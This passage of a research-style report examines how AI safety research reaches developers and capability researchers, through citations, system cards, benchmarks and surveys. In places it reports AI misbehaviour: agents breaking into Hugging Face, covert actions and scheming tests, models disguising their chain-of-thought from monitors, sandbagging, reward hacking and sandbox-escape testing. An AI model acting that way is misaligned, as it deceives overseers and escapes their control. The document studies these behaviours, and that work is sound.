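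The logit lens shows that a useful technique published on a forum can still enter academic research. It is a single success among thousands of posts, though, and the researchers who took it up were studying how models work, so it doesn't show that capability researchers read forums. Anyone with access to a model's weights could try the logit lens in a few lines of code and see at once whether it revealed anything. Logical induction had a preprint and a conference paper, but it offered people who train models nothing practical to try. Agent foundations probably loses some readers by being published on forums, but its lack of usable methods looks like a bigger reason why capability researchers rarely cite it.

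## Safety research in developers' own training and testing

When developers publish anything about how they test a model for safety or change its training, they usually do so in a system card, a policy document or a blog post. Citation studies tend to leave these out. Strauss and colleagues, for example, counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but excluded the companies' system cards.

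Developers' documents about their training and testing can show how they use safety research, which a citation count rarely does. But when a developer's practice matches a safety researcher's advice, the developer may have adopted it for another reason.

### What companies choose to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, a much narrower scope than ETO's. They went through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for safety terms in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They assigned each paper to the single category that fitted it best.

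| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its possible successors) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods, including agent foundations) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
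| Model organisms (models given a fault on purpose, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues explain this pattern by asking whether each subject helps a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, and they consider usefulness the largest benefit. The category includes both RLHF, which brings benefits quickly, and debate between AI systems, which may need years of work, so they expect companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF.

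Interpretability has weaker commercial support. It impresses potential recruits and may help engineers design better models, but it could also speed up regulation that depends on it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than incentives that all three companies share. (They give the total here as 17, although their own count is 19.)

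Companies have incentives to avoid some safety research. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it risks alarming the public, and may find it harder to defend itself in court because it knew how its products could go wrong. Research on safety by design does little for current products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting both subjects, as well as multi-agent safety. They thought companies might take up research on controlling untrusted AIs if outside researchers first showed that it was promising.

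By late 2026 OpenAI was using something very like AI control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolated computing environments. It also monitors its most advanced models in most settings. Teams of its strongest models regularly test the barriers, including by trying to contact other agents they shouldn't have access to, which is a multi-agent problem.

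That fits the prediction about control, but probably for a different reason. OpenAI dates many of the changes to July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An accident on that scale would push most companies towards containment even if no one there had read a paper on it.

The 80 papers also show what companies wrote, not which methods they used. A company with no papers on control could still have adopted control methods from people outside it.

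### Tests and policies from outside

System cards provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI developed the tests with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and its announcement names Apollo as a partner. OpenAI reported updated results in the GPT-5 system card.

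The two organisations also tried to reduce scheming by teaching models to read and reason about a set of rules against it before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they could tell they were being tested.

A newer example is OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, it was the first OpenAI card to report how well a model can control the wording of the reasoning it writes before answering. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Low scores are good because they suggest that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

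The test comes from a set of more than 14,000 tasks created by researchers at New York University, University College London, the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI. The tasks' origin is public because a paper on them accompanied the model's release.

OpenAI staff therefore worked with outside researchers to create both tests. Most outside tests may reach system cards through such joint work, since a company can adopt a test more easily when its own staff know how to run it.

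Developers also create tests in response to failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. Someone who saw only the finished tests might wrongly assume that they came from the research literature.

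Company policies on dangerous AI capabilities have a clearer outside origin. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023, and it counts twelve such policies. METR is describing its own success, but the order of events supports its account. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

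Developers also use some of safety researchers' vocabulary. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists risks the company wants to understand better, including "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) and "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR had already been testing whether models could replicate themselves. The terms are unusual enough that OpenAI very probably got them from safety researchers, but the announcement credits only "external experts" and "lessons from the field".

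A source named in a developer's framework may be a standard or a law rather than a research paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated by laws including the European Union's AI Act, and names the risk-management standard ISO 42001 as an influence. If a safety paper shaped a law or standard that a developer then followed, the developer's document would not show the paper's influence.

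The influence of research on safety cases is easier to trace. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power used them long before AI developers did. In 2024 Anthropic adopted a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and credited the institute. This is good evidence that the institute influenced what Anthropic wrote, but the company was presenting only sketches of safety cases. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

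### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer may also use a safety benchmark without doing much for safety, because some benchmark scores go up whenever a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing*, by a team mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measured how common such benchmarks are.

The team started with a table that had a row for each language model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the columns that varied most from model to model. That sum is the model's capability score:

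capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If there were only two benchmarks and their scores rose together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on each would score 1.41.

For the 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to compare each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. If two neighbours swapped places in a ranking of five models, the correlation would be 90%.

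The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them at about that level is hard to tell apart from a capability test. The team treated correlations below 40% as low. In the chat model results selected here, a higher score always means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
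|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on overseeing strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
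| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tested largely tracked general capability. If a developer releases a bigger model and reports a better TruthfulQA score, readers can't tell from the score whether the developer did any safety work. An improvement in sycophancy is better evidence of safety work, because more capable models were generally more sycophantic.

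A benchmark's formula can matter as much as its subject. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each correctly states its own chance of being right. Both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, another common measure for which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so a developer could report a better score as progress on honesty about uncertainty when the model had only learned more facts.

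*Safetywashing* describes how Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The questions in that part contain enough information to answer them, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included these questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, which show whether a model falls back on stereotypes.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, and safety researchers can move on to problems that scale won't fix. A developer can also isolate the effect of a safety method by testing the same model with and without it. *Safetywashing* accepts this but argues that people tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Its correlations come from models available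 by 2024, and it recommends checking them again as training methods change.

The term "scalable oversight" originally meant supervising hard-to-check work, but *Safetywashing* reports that people increasingly use it for giving models feedback on their reasoning steps to make them better at mathematics. The paper also found a 77.7% correlation between models' capability and their scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that its creators offered for oversight research. Counting everyone who uses GPQA would greatly overstate how many people work on oversight.

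### The rule against grading written reasoning

Outsiders can partly trace one safety recommendation from research to training practice. The recommendation is that training should score what a model does but not its written reasoning. Many current models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour, but this works only as long as the steps reveal something about what the model is doing. If training rewards reasoning that looks good or penalises reasoning that looks bad, the steps may become less informative.

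*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, made the broader case for protecting the ability to monitor models' reasoning, which it described as a fragile opportunity. Its roughly 40 authors, from universities, safety organisations and AI companies including OpenAI, asked developers to measure this ability, report the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

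OpenAI published its guidelines for safer training on 28 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines describe what developers should do, so they don't establish that OpenAI's own graders never see the reasoning.

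OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. It called this accidental, which implies that it was already trying to avoid it. The company also presented evidence that its ability to monitor the models had not suffered. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, mostly agreed after discussions with OpenAI staff.

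Chain-of-thought monitorability now appears throughout OpenAI's safety documents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls it a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, and OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before release. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted companies to agree on capability limits and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding one. OpenAI suggested criteria based on monitorability for the first limit.

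This matters more if models are becoming harder to monitor, and the evidence on that is mixed. The research behind the GPT-5.4 test found that one common kind of reinforcement learning made models much less able to control their written reasoning. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase that control, and it expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Both studies rely on indirect measures.

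### Influence or agreement

OpenAI's rule matches the recommendation, but this is weak evidence that the position paper influenced the company. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said that it could not train user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. In March 2025, four months before the position paper, it published research warning against training on the reasoning. OpenAI researchers helped write the position paper, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also an author of the November 2026 study.

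The company may have reached this view partly from experience. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates, without offering inside evidence, that strange passages in o3's reasoning alarmed OpenAI and prompted the March warning. Still, OpenAI could read its models' reasoning long before most outsiders could, so its researchers were well placed to notice a problem.

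Other developers could follow a similar rule for reasons unrelated to safety. DeepSeek, for instance, stopped scoring individual reasoning steps because of reward hacking. But it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, so it was not trying to leave the reasoning untouched.

There is better evidence of influence on measurement. The position paper recommended including results in system cards, and about eight months later OpenAI added a related measure to the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's lead authors, later joined OpenAI and contributed to the November study while there. His involvement makes independent invention less likely, though OpenAI already agreed with him when he joined. The November study cites a December 2025 paper for its definition of monitorability, so credit is already shifting to newer work.

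Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) uses the position paper differently. It lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to keep building advanced AI safely. One is that they would detect any reasoning about subverting them, and Apollo links to the position paper when it says that reasoning must remain legible. Apollo is now assessing OpenAI's models against these claims. Apollo staff also helped write the position paper, so here too some of the people who made the recommendation are applying it.

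If a developer used to grade its models' reasoning and stopped after reading the research, that would be convincing evidence of influence. Accepting a weaker model to keep the reasoning readable would at least show that a developer took the recommendation seriously. OpenAI says that its safety requirements slow down releases, but it has not published an example of either case.

### What outsiders cannot see

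All of this evidence comes from what developers chose to release. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons to keep safety research private. Publishing it may help competitors, since many safety methods also make products better. Details of a defence may also help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more work on robustness than the ten papers show. Some researchers just don't want to write a paper.

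Uptake is especially hard to judge when methods are unpublished. A company could improve an outside technique and use it in every training run without telling anyone. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have the user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results that would show which safeguards they use and how well those safeguards work. Even published numbers can be impossible to check. OpenAI has released figures on how well successive models predict text, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

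Outside researchers' access is improving a little. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the material its own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, this can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

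Apollo's terms allow it to publish unfavourable findings. However, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo can say how these removals affect the report.

These assessments concern the safety of models, and nobody has asked the evaluators to find out which research the engineers use. They might still learn some of this if, for example, an engineer mentioned that a forum post or a conversation at a conference had changed a training run, an influence that leaves no public record. Under the terms, Apollo could publish such a remark only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently.

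## What machine-learning researchers read and find convincing

Developers' documents can show that a company follows a safety recommendation, but they rarely show whether its engineers read the paper behind it. In a few studies, machine-learning researchers answered questions about safety research. Most of these studies measured whether the researchers knew its ideas or agreed with them, not whether they used them. A researcher can know an argument and reject it, or accept it without changing how they work.

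### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who supports AI safety work, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through informal recommendations. In the interviews, 76% said they had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

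Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Some who rejected the first argument expected developers to solve the problem during their normal work, or to catch it in tests before releasing a system. Others thought nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal.

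Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, and 95% replied. Of those followed up, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting to the people who had run the project. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also mean they became more sceptical. Few capability researchers come across safety research through a long private conversation with somebody who wants to discuss it.

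Researchers who agreed with the arguments usually did not want to work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 people who answered a question about doing so, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or an incentive. The others mostly had different priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems.

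### Which introductions they liked

In a later pilot study, Gates and a colleague had about 28 researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. They selected the researchers at random from people who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. Everyone received all eight introductions in the same order and scored each from 1 to 7 on three questions. The table gives the approximate rankings.

| Introduction | How much they liked it | How much they agreed | How informative it was |
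|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI changes as it scales up | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about AI | 2nd | 2nd (tied) | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman, case for language-processing researchers to engage with safety | 3rd (tied) | 2nd (tied) | 3rd |
| John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3rd (tied) | 2nd (tied) | 4th (tied) |
| Stuart Russell, short essay from 2014 | 3rd (tied) | 2nd (tied) | 4th (tied) |
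| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6th (tied) | not ranked | 4th (tied) |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6th (tied) | 6th (tied) | 4th (tied) |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on AI that seeks power | 8th | 6th (tied) | 8th |

Gates and the colleague concluded that the researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. The author's background can't fully explain the rankings, though. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano all helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but Steinhardt's piece ranked first, Schulman's in the middle and Christiano's near the bottom.

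Online commenters on the study raised a more serious problem, that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction. One commenter pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and go on working as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research exists. The study included no question about how much each item had changed anyone's mind.

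It is also unclear whether participants finished the longer items. Gates's talk took 48 minutes without the questions at the end, and one commenter said it was about twice as long as the other material. The organisers had no viewing statistics and assumed that most people had played it at a higher speed. Impatience might partly explain the low scores for Carlsmith's 37-minute talk, but Gates's longer talk came second. Participants also knew that Gates was running the study and would be paying them, although Gates reported that they seemed quite willing to criticise.

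### Support for safety research

Larger surveys have found wide support for safety research among people who publish at the main conferences. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 524 responded. Only 3% said they weren't at all familiar with AI safety, and 15% chose "very familiar", which the scale described as having worked on the topic. 68% said AI safety should have a higher priority than it had then.

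A similar survey in 2016 had found that just under half of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, but the two surveys defined safety differently. The 2019 definition included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. It would have covered most work on adversarial examples, so the 15% who had worked on "safety" could include many people who had never read anything about alignment.

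AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and 70% wanted safety research to get more priority, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One version of the question defined safety research more narrowly, as research mainly aimed at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities, so the high support doesn't seem to depend on counting ordinary engineering as safety.

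Supporting safety research didn't always mean taking the worries behind it seriously. In the same survey, about 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, though respondents may have been thinking of the general public and not of safety researchers.

The newest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and that about 10% replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey asked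 about such outcomes in four ways, and one version already had a median of 10%, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll took place in October 2026, after a summer of widely reported incidents, so a researcher could easily have become worried by reading the news. Neither result shows whether respondents had read any safety research.

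### Knowledge of safety concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested respondents' knowledge of particular ideas. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field knew through a safety fellowship.

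Respondents rated their familiarity with four safety concepts and four ordinary machine-learning concepts. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

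| Concept | Academics who had at most heard of it | All respondents who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

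According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well, and more had heard of it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning, so some of the gap exists because people know less about subjects outside their own. Still, academics were more than twice as likely to be unfamiliar with scalable oversight as with empirical risk minimisation, even though scalable oversight has its own research literature at the main conferences.

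Some people agreed with the ideas without knowing the vocabulary. Although 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Most (77%) thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions about these risks, at least a fifth held both views.

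Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity predicted only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation may also have arisen because people who were already worried read more, or because the sample included safety researchers, who knew the terms and took the risks seriously.

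### Whether reading changes minds

Field's survey randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages and asked for their views before and after they read it. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

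Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, its result is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't met the arguments. The contrast with Gates's interviews is less sharp than it looks, because Field compared people's answers before and after reading, while Gates asked people whether they thought a much longer conversation had affected them.

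Respondents found Stuart Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. It came from the 2014 essay that ranked in the middle of Gates's list. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI Impacts had also shown researchers an excerpt from Russell's argument in its first survey and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. The essay did well against a dramatic forecast and an older warning about other technologies, but less well against technical writing by machine-learning researchers. That fits the preference for technical material, though the two groups were small and answered different questions.

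### Papers shared on social media

In all these studies, somebody gave the researchers a text or an argument. Normally, researchers have to find what to read among thousands of new papers, and many rely on social media to do so. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts that regularly post new AI papers to a large audience. AK, the larger source, had shared 9,171 papers and Aran Komatsuzaki 1,273, with considerable overlap.

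The team matched each shared paper with an unshared one from the same conference or journal and the same year, with a similar topic, number of authors and author prominence. The median paper shared by AK had 24 citations, compared with 14 for its matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The abstract describes this as two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates AK's ratio of 1.7.

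The two accounts might simply be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. To adjust for this, Weissburg and colleagues used the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. A tweet shouldn't change a review score, so any lead that shared papers have in review scores should come from their quality or other hidden advantages. The estimated effect of sharing is then:

effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

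Here Y is the share of papers that are highly cited, N is the share with high review scores, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean shared and unshared papers. Suppose 60% of shared papers and 41% of unshared papers are highly cited, a gap of 19 percentage points. If 53% of shared papers and 49% of unshared papers have high review scores, four of those 19 points probably reflect hidden advantages. The estimated effect of sharing is then (60 − 53) − (41 − 49) = 15 points.

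Before the adjustment, shared papers in the real data were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced the estimates, but all stayed above zero.

This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that sharing increases citations. The accounts posted half of the papers within a day of release and 95% within a week, so they weren't reacting to citations. But the calculation assumes that hidden advantages help a paper equally with reviewers and with later readers. A paper that comes with a popular free model might impress reviewers only moderately and still collect many citations. The matching also didn't account for where the authors worked, and Strauss and colleagues found that company papers receive far more citations than university papers. Only 939 of the 7,222 matched pairs had review scores for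 both papers.

Weissburg and colleagues also mention randomised trials that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Such trials are much better evidence of cause, but they argue that the two accounts they studied have far larger audiences than those in earlier studies. Ordinary tweets may well do very little, and if sharing does matter, its effect probably depends on who does it. *TweetPap* (2021) found correlations between retweets and citations of only −0.06 to 0.24 in three groups of well-cited, widely retweeted papers. It also found that automated bots ran nine of the ten accounts that posted the most preprints.

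### The route from publication to citation

About 70% of capability researchers want safety research to have more priority, and few think it wastes time, so hostility doesn't seem to be the main reason they cite so little of it. Many don't know particular lines of work, and those who become interested often can't find a problem that suits their skills, so a safety paper can get few citations even when its audience is sympathetic. Surveys rarely ask whether researchers use such work, but Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 language-processing researchers how often they used interpretability ideas in their daily work.

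The social media results suggest that whether a paper gets seen can depend on a couple of people with large followings. Weissburg and colleagues didn't report safety papers separately, so we don't know whether the two accounts share them as readily as other work. Their study covered only papers with a page on arXiv or Hugging Face, and much of the research posted on forums has neither. This gives some support to the advice that forum authors should write preprints, even if they don't submit them to a conference.

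### Staff at leading developers

These studies provide the least evidence about the people who train the most advanced models. Nearly all recruited participants through conference papers, and leading companies now publish fewer of these. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably under-represents these companies' researchers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered their survey were more likely to work in universities than people who didn't answer. Field's industry group had at most 18 people, who could work at any company that employs machine-learning engineers.

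The evidence about staff at the leading companies is mainly personal testimony. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood them well but were caught in a race, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is the impression of one former employee who left in protest. Even if he is right, people can understand the stakes without reading safety papers.

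The non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 people and first released 12 of them, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges they are not representative. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and they would know the safety literature even if their colleagues in capability research never read it.

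## Three explanations for low citation

Most capability researchers say they support safety research, but many lines of it get few citations from them. The work may not be good enough (quality). Capability researchers may rarely see it, because it is published in places they don't read and uses unfamiliar terms (boundaries). Or they may know the work and think well of it, but find it unhelpful for what they are trying to do (priorities).

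All three explanations could apply to the same paper, but it matters which has the most effect because the remedies differ. Safety researchers could respond to a quality problem by doing better research and to a boundary problem by publishing elsewhere, but neither would help much if priorities are the cause.

### What each explanation predicts

If low quality is the cause, the safety papers that capability researchers ignore should also get low scores from reviewers who don't know who wrote them, and the papers' results should replicate less often.

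If boundaries between research communities explain the low citation, we would expect capability researchers to cite a safety paper published at a machine-learning conference, in vocabulary they know, more than one of similar content and quality posted on a forum. We would also expect safety researchers to overlook relevant capability papers.

If priorities are the cause, methods that make models perform better should spread regardless of who invented them, as RLHF did. Other work should get few citations even from people who have read and respect it.

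A low citation count alone isn't enough to tell these three explanations apart. Suppose a theorist posts a roughly written proof on a forum, and the result doesn't improve any model. All three predict that capability researchers won't cite it.

### Review scores and citations

The best-known test of reviewers' judgement in AI took place at NeurIPS in 2014, when the programme chairs had two committees separately review the same set of papers, about 10% of the submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

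The chairs returned to the data seven years later. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, personal opinion made up half of the variation in scores. Reviewers may disagree even more than this suggests. Under the model, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of about 0.75 (1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3)), but the actual correlation was 0.55.

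Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with citations and found no significant relationship among accepted papers. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. Among the papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations, and one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

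Newer studies mostly find weak positive correlations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) examined about 15,000 accepted papers, and *ReviewGuard* (2026) tested 1,000. The exception is *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which found much stronger correlations in a sample of 126. The studies measure correlation slightly differently.

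| Source | Papers | Correlation between review score and citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | 414 accepted at NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | 680 rejected from NeurIPS 2014 | 0.22 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | 7,801 accepted at NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 0.09 to 0.10, depending on the year |
| Hoepner and colleagues | 4,920 accepted at ICLR 2018–2023 | 0.15 |
| *ReviewGuard* | 1,000 accepted | 0.18 |
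| *Comparative Evaluation* | 126 from ICLR | 0.43 for accepted papers, 0.41 for rejected |

These figures understate the effect of quality for two reasons. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation. Scores are also noisy, which weakens it too. If scores for rejected papers at NeurIPS 2014 were as noisy as scores for the papers both committees reviewed, removing the noise would raise the correlation for rejected papers from 0.22 to about 0.30 (0.22 divided by the square root of 0.55).

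Even a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation in citations unexplained. In one sample of papers submitted to ICML 2023, half had at least 4 citations after 16 months and a quarter had at least 11. With that much spread, a paper one standard deviation below average in quality would get roughly a third fewer citations. Lower quality, as judged by reviewers, could therefore explain a moderate shortfall, but probably not why capability researchers almost never cite some lines of safety research.

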